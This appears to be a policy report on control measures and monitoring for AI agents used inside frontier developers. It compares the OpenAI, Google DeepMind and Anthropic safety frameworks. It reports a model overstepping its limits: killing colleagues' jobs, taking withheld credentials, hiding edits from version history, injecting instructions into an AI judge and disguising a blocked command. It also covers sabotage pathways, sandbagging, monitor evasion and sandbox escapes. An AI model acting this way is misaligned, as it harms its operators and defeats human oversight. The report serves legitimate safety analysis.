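# Control measures for AI used inside frontier developers: what safety frameworks promise, what is in operation, and how outsiders can check

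## Why developers need safeguards for AI used inside the company

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff also use these models to write software, run experiments, support company operations and do part of the research that leads to the next model, often before anyone outside the company has access. This is usually called internal deployment. Most of the concern is about agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line or a code repository to work through long tasks with little human involvement. Control measures are safeguards that limit the damage an agent can do if it does not behave as its developer intended. For example, a second AI model can review the agent's actions, or a set of permissions can keep the agent away from certain files.

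The most advanced systems will be used inside their developers first, and the primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of this stage appeared to be absent. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The more than two dozen sources are anonymous, so it is hard to judge how much more powerful the unreleased models are. But if the companies do keep future models internal, internal deployment will be the only way those models are used, rather than a stage before release. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios on the record that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

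### One model's first six weeks

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It published the model's *System Card* (2026), an account of the model's tests and behaviour, six weeks later, on 7 April. Even then, it gave outside access only to selected partners for defensive security work. In the meantime, staff used the model widely, often through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for coding agents. Because the model was more reliable than earlier ones, they tended to give it broader permissions and check on it less often.

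Incidents from those weeks of testing and use show some of what such an agent can reach. A researcher asked it to end one evaluation job on a shared server, and it ended everyone's similar jobs despite specific warnings to be careful. Another employee wanted some code-related material, and the model posted it publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In several cases it obtained credentials or other resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, sometimes by reading the memory of running processes. Once, it found a way to edit files without permission and made sure the edits would not appear in the version history. When an AI judge kept rejecting its code, it tried to slip the judge an instruction that would change the verdict.

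Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all from earlier versions of the model. It found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. These figures come from the company's own automated review, which can miss incidents, so they are better read as minimums.

Anthropic had checked the model for problems beforehand, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. With earlier models, staff could start using a new version as soon as the tests run during training looked good enough. This time the company held the model back from agentic work for 24 hours while specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

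Anthropic explains that its automated tests have trouble imitating very long working sessions. Rare behaviour takes many transcripts to find, and a small group of testers cannot produce the variety of situations that a whole company does. A 24-hour limit also pushes people to focus on the most blatant failures. The company acknowledges that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them. This account is broadly credible because a developer has little reason to invent such an admission, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the details.

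### Misalignment, deceptive alignment and sabotage

A model is misaligned to the extent that it pursues aims its developer did not intend, or pursues the intended aims by means the developer would reject. The Mythos incidents look like the second, milder kind. Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the model was using unwanted means to try to finish the task a user had given it, and that it had no unrelated hidden goal.

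Deceptive alignment is the harder case. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which evaluates frontier models independently of their developers, describes it in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) as a model appearing to share its developers' objectives when monitored while secretly pursuing conflicting ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* uses the term "scheming" for much the same behaviour. Anthropic found no significant evidence of this in Mythos Preview. But when it examined the model's internal activity, it found that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. This doesn't make the model deceptive, but it does make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how the model will behave at work. If a model were deceptively aligned, its good behaviour in tests would be close to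 no evidence at all.

Sabotage is harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative against its developer's work, safeguards or interests, or against third parties. Anthropic uses a narrower definition in its 2025 pilot risk report, which assesses the danger its models pose. In the passage METR quotes in its review of the report, sabotage risk comes from "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic lists nine pathways to such an outcome. For example, a model could deliberately do poor work on safety research (sandbagging), plant weaknesses in code for later misaligned models to exploit, or corrupt the data that will train its successors. It could also copy itself out of the company or set up a persistent rogue deployment, a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

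Most of these pathways are open mainly to models used inside an AI developer. For example, a coding agent that helps prepare its successor's training data has a way to corrupt that data, which an ordinary customer's chatbot lacks.

### Alignment and control

A developer can respond in two ways. Alignment means trying to make the model well-behaved, through training and tests of what the training achieved. Control means assuming that the model may be misaligned anyway and limiting the harm it can do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly this distinction when it recommends that outside evaluators look at three areas of internal AI use: monitoring of agents, restrictions on what agents may do, and the alignment of the model itself. The first two belong to control.

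In one episode, control measures stopped an early version of Mythos when its alignment failed. The model was running in Claude Code's auto mode, a setting in which an automatic check can block an agent's commands. The check stopped it from launching a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the command and tried again, and a further automatic check stopped that attempt too.

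Developers are working to improve alignment, and Anthropic says that changes in training greatly improved the final version of Mythos Preview. But the company describes the model as both the best-aligned it had released and probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can put clients in more danger because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs. Similarly, people give a better-behaved agent more trust and access, so its rare failures do more harm. On this reasoning, progress in alignment can increase the need for control.

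A great advantage of control is that developers can use it without settling whether a model is deceptive. A permission that keeps an agent out of a directory works the same way for a reckless agent and a scheming one. The weakness of control is that it has to stay ahead of the agent's abilities. During the 24-hour review, Anthropic's testers found the new model meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing covert side-tasks without a monitor flagging them. A researcher who spoke to Mills expected that models smarter than their developers would succeed in tricking them, and that many existing safeguards would then stop working. Nobody can say when that would happen, but the prospect is a reason to treat control as a possibly temporary supplement to alignment.

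### Why safeguards against malicious customers do not cover this

The extensive safeguards that developers already run on their public products mostly don't carry over to internal use, because they are designed to stop customers with bad intentions from getting the model's help. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic vetted the partners who got access and ran classifiers, which are automatic detectors that look for signs of cyber misuse. These sort activity by how likely it is to be harmful. Building a computer worm falls under prohibited use, for example, while searching for software vulnerabilities is often legitimate. In the case of the researcher who wanted to end a single evaluation job, the user was a trusted employee and the request was harmless. A detector for malicious requests would have flagged nothing, because the harm came from how the model carried out the request.

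The model used internally may also differ from the one customers use. OpenAI notes in its October 2026 post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards, for testing. An internal agent also works among the systems that produce and oversee AI models, whereas a customer's agent ordinarily works in the customer's own files.

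Security against theft helps somewhat more. Anthropic puts significant additional protection around the systems that hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this also makes it harder for an agent to copy itself out. But companies have designed such measures largely to stop outside intruders, and an internal agent already works inside the company's systems.

When a public product misbehaves, users notice and complain, and the company often fixes it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal deployment produces no such feedback, even though a company's choices about it shape the systems it later releases.

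OpenAI now treats these situations separately. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment once a model is released to the public.

### Where safety frameworks came from

The main public statements on this subject are safety frameworks, documents in which developers say which model capabilities they watch for and which safeguards each one requires. Most frameworks set capability thresholds. Once tests show that a model has reached a threshold, such as being able to significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, the framework requires further safeguards.

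METR introduced the concept in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such protocols under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. In December 2025, METR counted twelve that had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR had also counted twelve in March 2025, when it noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, so the total depends slightly on which documents are included.

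Developers designed the frameworks mainly around misuse. All twelve include deployment mitigations, which METR defines as measures against "the unauthorized use of a model's dangerous capabilities". The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. For the first two, the danger METR describes is a malicious person with a capable model. Only some of the frameworks address threats such as deceptive alignment.

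### Five levels of adoption

Saying that a company "has a safeguard" can mean any of five things, from least to most advanced: the company has stated an intention, made a conditional commitment, put the safeguard into operation, tested it, or had it tested by outsiders.

xAI supplies a plain example of a stated intention. It describes its framework as covering thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize", which leaves it free not to. Amazon makes a conditional commitment: if evaluations show that a model has crossed one of its critical thresholds, the development team will apply appropriate safeguards. That is a real promise, but nothing falls due until Amazon's evaluations show a crossing, and the word "appropriate" leaves a lot open.

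OpenAI's *Control Room*, a November 2026 post, describes a central system that tracks the jobs on the company's research computers that use AI models, and that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks whether that job still has permission to continue. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI has already deployed the system across its research infrastructure. It is unclear how well the system works. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not disclosed independent benchmark results or how often it has used the system to end a job.

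Tests by both developers and outsiders have found weaknesses in safeguards for internal AI. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the barriers around its training environment, and it says the findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

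Both of these tests found weaknesses. The scale measures how much evidence there is for a safeguard, not how well the safeguard works. An untested safeguard may have just as many undiscovered weaknesses.

A published framework establishes only that a developer has stated an intention or made a conditional commitment. It does not establish whether a monitor is running, what share of internal agent activity the monitor examines, or whether anyone reads the flags it raises, even if the text includes claims about these things. OpenAI had published a framework more than a year before its models escaped an internal test in July 2026 and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

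System cards and engineering posts describe practice, but they are accounts from an interested party, and are more persuasive when the company reports its own failures than when it reports success. Even an honest description can leave out important facts. If Anthropic had announced in February 2026 only that it reviewed Mythos Preview before internal use, the statement would have been accurate, but readers could not have known from it that the review had missed the worst behaviour. Charnock and colleagues argue that risks that depend on a developer's live systems and internal practices are difficult, perhaps impossible, to assess directly and securely from material the company can share outside.

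Better disclosure would narrow the gap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report on the capabilities of their internal models, how staff use them, the safety measures around them and who governs that use. Outsiders would then know what to check, but someone would still have to do the checking.

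## What the published frameworks promise

Developers revise their safety frameworks often. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, and at least five of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 have changed since.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, is the oldest of the major texts still in force. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one by December. OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* gave the model Astra the highest cybersecurity rating.

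OpenAI also has a similarly named document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. It includes risk tiers for loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. When it published this document in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including for internal practices that go beyond the law.

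Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is at version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. Meta replaced its earlier framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026. xAI's latest framework, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, is dated 30 June 2026, and Microsoft's latest, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is dated February 2026. Amazon has a Frontier Model Safety Framework, which METR included in its comparison.

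### Three frameworks compared

The table shows how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic deal with the risk that a model used inside the company is misaligned. Some of the Google DeepMind entries come from the 2025 versions of its framework and are marked with that date.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name deceptive alignment or sabotage? | It covers misalignment, including deception and scheming | Yes. Misalignment shares a section with AI research ability | Yes. Sabotage has its own threshold |
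| What triggers a safeguard? | A "High" rating in cybersecurity | Capability levels for AI research, with lower "tracked" levels in some domains | Heavy reliance on a model, broad access, and enough skill to make serious sabotage plausible |
| What does internal use require? | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment | A safety-case review before large-scale internal deployment, at advanced research levels (2025) | A published account of the model's behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk |
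| Is it mandatory or illustrative? | Sufficient safeguards are mandatory. The listed examples are illustrative | The review is mandatory. Google DeepMind called its monitoring levels exploratory (2025) | Reporting is mandatory. The stricter industry-wide recommendations are not binding |
| Who decides that it suffices? | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group. The board can overrule | An internal governance body (2025) | Senior executives, with roles for the board and an independent trust |
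| Who can waive it? | Leadership can accept remaining risk, and the company can lower requirements if a rival acts less safely | The company can revise the text, and its adoption may depend on other developers (2025) | The company can revise the policy |

The choice of trigger makes a big practical difference. Suppose a developer has a model that is excellent at machine-learning research and mediocre at hacking. OpenAI would probably rate it High for self-improvement, which means it helps about as much as giving every researcher a mid-career research engineer as an assistant. That rating calls for tighter security, but not for safeguards against misalignment. If the model reached one of Google DeepMind's advanced research levels, Google DeepMind would have to review a safety case before using it widely. At Anthropic, the result would depend on how the model was used. It could fall below the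 sabotage threshold as a customer chatbot and above it once staff let it work on training its successor.

Anthropic's trigger seems the best suited to internal deployment. Most of the pathways to sabotage described earlier depend on access inside the company, and a good hacking score is an indirect sign of that access. But a trigger based on reliance and access requires more judgement. OpenAI can run hacking tests and compare the results with a definition, whereas Anthropic has to decide how much reliance counts as "highly relied on".

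### OpenAI's rule for models with High cyber capability

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. For a model with this rating, OpenAI must have strong security controls, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment.

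Hacking ability is relevant to misalignment because a model that can break into well-defended systems may also be able to escape the systems meant to contain it, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

The rule doesn't prescribe a particular safeguard, but an appendix lists claims that OpenAI might make about a model, with ways of gathering evidence for each. OpenAI could argue that the model applies human values even in unfamiliar situations, or that it reliably follows instructions. OpenAI could also argue that people can oversee the model effectively because monitoring is hard to evade, or that the surrounding system would prevent harm whatever the model tried, for example because the model has no internet access. OpenAI presents the list as illustrative and acknowledges that many of the techniques need more research.

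Only oversight and containment are control measures. Since OpenAI can choose which claims to rely on, it could in principle satisfy the rule with evidence of good alignment and no monitor. Such evidence alone would be a weak basis for trusting a highly capable model, especially one whose private reasoning, like Mythos Preview's, often considers whether it is being tested.

The procedure is more definite. OpenAI staff describe the safeguards and the evidence for them in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

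OpenAI might rate a new coding model High in March and want all its engineers to start using it in April. It would comply if, before April, it tested a monitor against simulated sabotage, restricted what the model may do, and documented both, and if the Safety Advisory Group found this sufficient and the leadership agreed. It would also comply if it used some other measure that isn't in the appendix, as long as the same people found it sufficient.

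If OpenAI gave the model to all its engineers with only its usual defences against intruders and malicious customers, it would break the rule, because those defences don't address misalignment. It would also break the rule if it finished the misalignment safeguards in May, in time for a public release in June, because the internal deployment would already have been large-scale for a month.

Other cases are much harder to judge. OpenAI gives no figure for "large-scale". Fifty engineers trying out the model might not qualify, but one researcher running ten thousand copies perhaps should. The framework also sets no minimum for the share of sessions a monitor must read or how quickly it must raise a flag. Even an outsider with full knowledge of OpenAI's systems could therefore struggle to tell whether the company had complied. The 2026 dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex concerned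 this rule.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, credits the company with prominently covering misalignment during internal deployment, after a previous version with a single sentence on alignment. But it calls the proposed safeguards inadequate. It also objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how much assurance they must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment", and that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers them. The last objection is the most serious, because even if OpenAI added numbers to remove the vagueness, the rule would still miss a model that is excellent at research but mediocre at hacking.

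#### Lowering the requirements

*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* drew attention to a provision that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets conditions for doing so. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

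This reasoning works reasonably well for misuse, because a refusal from OpenAI's model prevents less harm if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model. But an agent that corrupts OpenAI's training data does just as much damage at OpenAI whether or not a competitor has been careless, so the reasoning works badly for sabotage. The provision nevertheless covers OpenAI's safeguards in general.

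#### The Critical level

Critical, the level above High, requires safeguards during development as well as before deployment. Version 2 didn't specify those safeguards, but OpenAI committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had. Astra became the first model at this level, and *Path to Astra* explains the safeguards that critical capabilities require, including alignment and monitoring. The rules for OpenAI's most dangerous models are therefore split between the framework and this launch-period post.

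OpenAI also reports doing more than its framework requires. In its November post on managing frontier risk, OpenAI says that it monitors all internal deployments in which frontier models use tools, and that a model needs a safety review before it can advance from research to internal deployment. The post says only that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Version 2 of the framework doesn't list the monitoring as a requirement, so OpenAI could stop it for a model rated below High without breaking the framework.

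### Google DeepMind: monitoring and the ability to undermine control

Google DeepMind has tied monitoring more directly to the danger it addresses. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, dealt with deceptive alignment by defining two levels of "instrumental reasoning", which here roughly means the ability to scheme.

A model reaches the lower level when it understands its own situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that it might significantly undermine human control unless the company adds safeguards. Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of the model's explicit reasoning, such as its chain of thought, for this level. A model reaches the higher level when the company can no longer rule out this danger even with such monitoring. Google DeepMind had no safeguard ready for the higher level and said it was researching the problem.

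Under this approach, the argument for safety changes as models improve. As long as a model can't evade basic oversight, the company can rely on that inability. Once the model might evade it, the company needs a monitor to catch it. If the model might fool the monitor too, the company needs something else. Evaluators can test part of this by asking a model to complete a side task without a monitor detecting it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

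As with control in general, the company doesn't need to know whether a model has hidden aims. But the tests have to measure stealth, and a stealthy model may have reason to hide it. A monitor that reads reasoning also misses plans that the model doesn't write down. Google DeepMind acknowledges this monitoring problem in its higher level, but the company still has to notice when a model has reached that level.

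In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described these levels as an exploratory approach. Version 3.0 of its framework added a firmer measure by extending safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. The company was already reviewing safety cases, which are structured arguments that the remaining risk is manageable, before releasing models that reached relevant capability levels. It connected research ability with misalignment because such models might act without anyone directing them and because developers would probably build them into the process of making and deploying AI.

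According to the outside summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 merges the misalignment and AI research domains. It also introduces Tracked Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind applies only in certain domains. These levels call for proportionate assessment and mitigation once a risk is significant but before it becomes critical.

An earlier case shows how such advance warning can work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels listed for weapons, cyber or AI research. But it reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, so the company evaluated it more often and brought forward its mitigations. This is a sensible way to avoid discovering a critical capability after the fact. For internal use, though, a safety case is still required only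 when a model reaches the relevant critical level for AI research, and a company may use a model extensively below that level.

Under the 2025 versions, an internal governance body would decide whether a safety case was adequate, and Google DeepMind's adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. Version 3.1 sets out a fuller process, with separate steps for assessing the inherent risk, choosing mitigations, assessing the remaining risk and deciding whether to accept it. Separating the last two steps helps because engineers are better placed to judge how large a risk is than whether it is worth taking.

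### Anthropic's move from fixed safeguards to risk reports

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, looked much more like a set of fixed rules. The policy paired levels of capability with packages of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic pledged to pause if it couldn't put the next package in place in time, but it has since dropped that pledge.

For misalignment, Anthropic's older policy relied on a threshold called AI R&D-4. In the 2025 versions, a model crossed it if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work. Anthropic would then have to produce an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had mitigated them.

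In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. However, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 even though it had judged that the threshold didn't require it.

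Version 3.0 followed two weeks later and made risk reports central to the policy. The reports must cover what models can do, how they might cause harm, which mitigations are active, how much risk remains and why Anthropic believes the benefits justify that risk. The company publishes the reports with some redactions.

Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its sabotage threshold applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. These models must plausibly be able to carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models used extensively inside major AI companies.

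Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that such sabotage won't happen. At first, the argument can be simple and rest on the model's limitations. As models improve, the argument will probably need some combination of access restrictions, code review, monitoring, evidence that the model can't commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive people.

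Anthropic says its Risk Reports will describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring practices and the overall level of risk. It also expects to meet the industry recommendation, but won't guarantee this because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

In this part of its plan, Anthropic therefore makes a firm promise only to report. If it monitored a tenth of its internal agents and said so accurately, it would have done what the plan requires here, even if the report did not persuade readers that a tenth was enough. An accurate description of poor safeguards would not comply with OpenAI's rule. But that rule requires much less public disclosure, and a reader who knows that the figure is a tenth can at least object to it.

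Anthropic aims to have independent parties review its Risk Reports. Version 3.2 of its safety framework gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in choosing the company's board, the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. Since February 2026, a revised reporting policy has also given employees a way to ask informally about possible violations.

#### The threshold for automated AI research

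The policy is stricter for models that automate AI research. Anthropic will consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects double the previous rate of progress, and that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The doubling applies to the logarithm of progress, so the yearly gain is squared rather than doubled. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would mean achieving two years of such gains, or 81-fold (9 × 9), in one year. Anthropic warns that making each researcher twice as productive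 would not necessarily double the rate.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on what current models had shown. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the definition includes progress that Anthropic expects. This flexible wording led Anthropic to act earlier than it would have if the definition had required observed results.

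The determination matters for internal agents because this part of the policy has the most specific plan for monitoring them. Anthropic says it will achieve an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development activities and uses AI systems to analyse the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders, and training that departs from the public document describing how its models should behave. Anthropic also plans systematic alignment assessments and Risk Reports with at least one disinterested outside reviewer.

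Its recommendation to the industry at this threshold is stricter still. A developer should be able to stop even its chief executive from getting around the rules for internal use. The developer should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence about their own safety.

The "eyes on everything" plan is close to a fixed requirement for monitoring, since a large stretch of unlogged training work would clearly fall short of it. But the table that contains the plan summarizes commitments made elsewhere, and Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate public document, as "not hard commitments". It plans to grade itself publicly on them. In April, for example, it announced that it had launched its planned ambitious security research projects, and replaced that goal with more detailed goals for running them.

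Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the law. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a charge by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin's wider criticism by pointing to costly steps the company had taken for safety. If Calvin is right about the framework, Anthropic's written promises about monitoring its own agents are mainly in its voluntary policy.

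### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Most of the other large developers now name loss of control as a risk. Loss of control is one of three areas in Meta's new framework, along with cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta described the section as new when it announced the change. The company identifies possible catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them, with help from internal and sometimes external experts. It has also started publishing Safety & Preparedness Reports, beginning with one for its model Muse Spark.

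xAI lists loss of control alongside risks such as offensive cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in doing so. Microsoft has separate capability thresholds for advanced autonomy and for loss of control. Amazon's framework contains the conditional commitment described earlier.

This improves on frameworks that covered only misuse, but naming a risk doesn't by itself protect internal systems. If a company evaluates a model for loss of control shortly before release, its staff may already have been using the model for weeks. A threshold helps with internal deployment only if someone checks the model against it before that deployment begins or keeps checking during it.

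### The argument over flexible wording

Developers have a good case that they can't write all the rules in advance. Anthropic's first policy included two precise rules that seem to have done little to make anyone safer. One set an interval of three months between evaluations. Anthropic missed it by three days in 2024, and says the delay gave its teams time to do the tests better. The other required evaluations to leave a safety buffer for models trained with six times as much computing power, but no available technique could establish such a buffer with confidence. In its review of that year, Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility, and it extended the interval to six months.

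A second argument, from Anthropic, is that if one developer paused to implement safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. When it announced version 3.0, the company presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and improve transparency and accountability (Anthropic, 2026).

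Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change in more detail, speaking for himself rather than for Anthropic. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. But he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. He says readers who thought the company couldn't back out of its commitments had misunderstood.

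Mowshowitz rejects much of this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, he argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this makes future coordination between companies and governments harder, though he credits the company with openly admitting that it would not keep them. His companion post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks the policy ultimately depends on trusting Anthropic, because the company can change the text at any time and judges for itself what counts as a strong argument. He still expects the policy to have some influence, mainly through the regular reports and the veto points it creates for senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

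He also notices a problem with separating the company's plans from its recommendations. Anthropic presents the recommendations as what it would take to keep catastrophic risk low across the industry, so if it does less than it recommends, it is doing too little by its own standard. Anthropic would answer that one company can't keep the industry's risk low on its own. That is true, but it excuses some shortfalls better than others. A developer that pauses falls behind its competitors, whereas monitoring its own agents takes money and computing power. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. That is a lot, but a company can spend that much and keep training, so competition is a much weaker excuse for vague wording about monitors than for vague wording about pauses.

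Even a precise limit may not stop a company from releasing a model that exceeds it. In 2025, xAI's framework set a limit of 50% on a model's rate of dishonesty on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that a week after publishing the framework, xAI announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. The company argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The critique disputes this reasoning because coding agents are not an obvious exception to concerns about loss of control.

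The limit was a poor one, because most people wouldn't want a model that lies in almost half of such tests near a training system, and even a low score wouldn't have ruled out sabotage. But because xAI had published a number, anyone could compare it with the model card and see that the company had exceeded it. Nobody could check a promise to use appropriate safeguards in this way. In a milder case, Anthropic could report its three-day delay as a lapse only because its policy had named an interval.

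Developers could keep much of the flexibility they want and still be more specific about results. A framework could let engineers choose a monitor's design and replace it when they find a better one, while requiring that it examine every agent session that touches training code, catch a stated share of simulated sabotage, and send serious flags to a person within an hour. If the numbers turned out to be wrong, as Anthropic's early ones did, the company would have to change them publicly and explain why.

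That still leaves open who judges the result. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises the frameworks for weak enforcement and no clear decision authority. Anthropic concedes part of this in its policy, noting that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. The frameworks currently depend almost entirely on developers' willingness to apply safeguards to internal agents.

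## How developers monitor their internal agents

Developers monitor an internal agent by recording what it does and checking the record for signs of trouble. People can't do most of this checking. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives the example of checking more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer, which it calls impractical if not impossible. Another AI model therefore usually reads the record, and people look only at what it flags.

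OpenAI's system is probably the easiest for outsiders to follow, because the company described it in March, August and October 2026 and two outside groups examined it in the summer. On the five-level scale, it is a safeguard in operation that both the company and outsiders have tested. But OpenAI has changed the system a lot since the outsiders tested it.

### One session from start to finish

Suppose that in November 2026 an engineer at OpenAI asks Codex, the company's coding agent, to find out why a test keeps failing. The agent may be able to reach the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese-language summary of OpenAI's November post.

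The system keeps all the engineer's messages, the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it acts), every command the agent runs and every result. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI passes only problematic-looking interactions to human reviewers, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they read. Reviewers therefore probably never see a session in which nothing looks wrong.

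Some workloads go first through activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains that OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, even if this produces false alarms. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity they clear to the next stage. Internal Codex sessions and frontier runs of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for its results on tasks, skip the probes and go straight to that stage.

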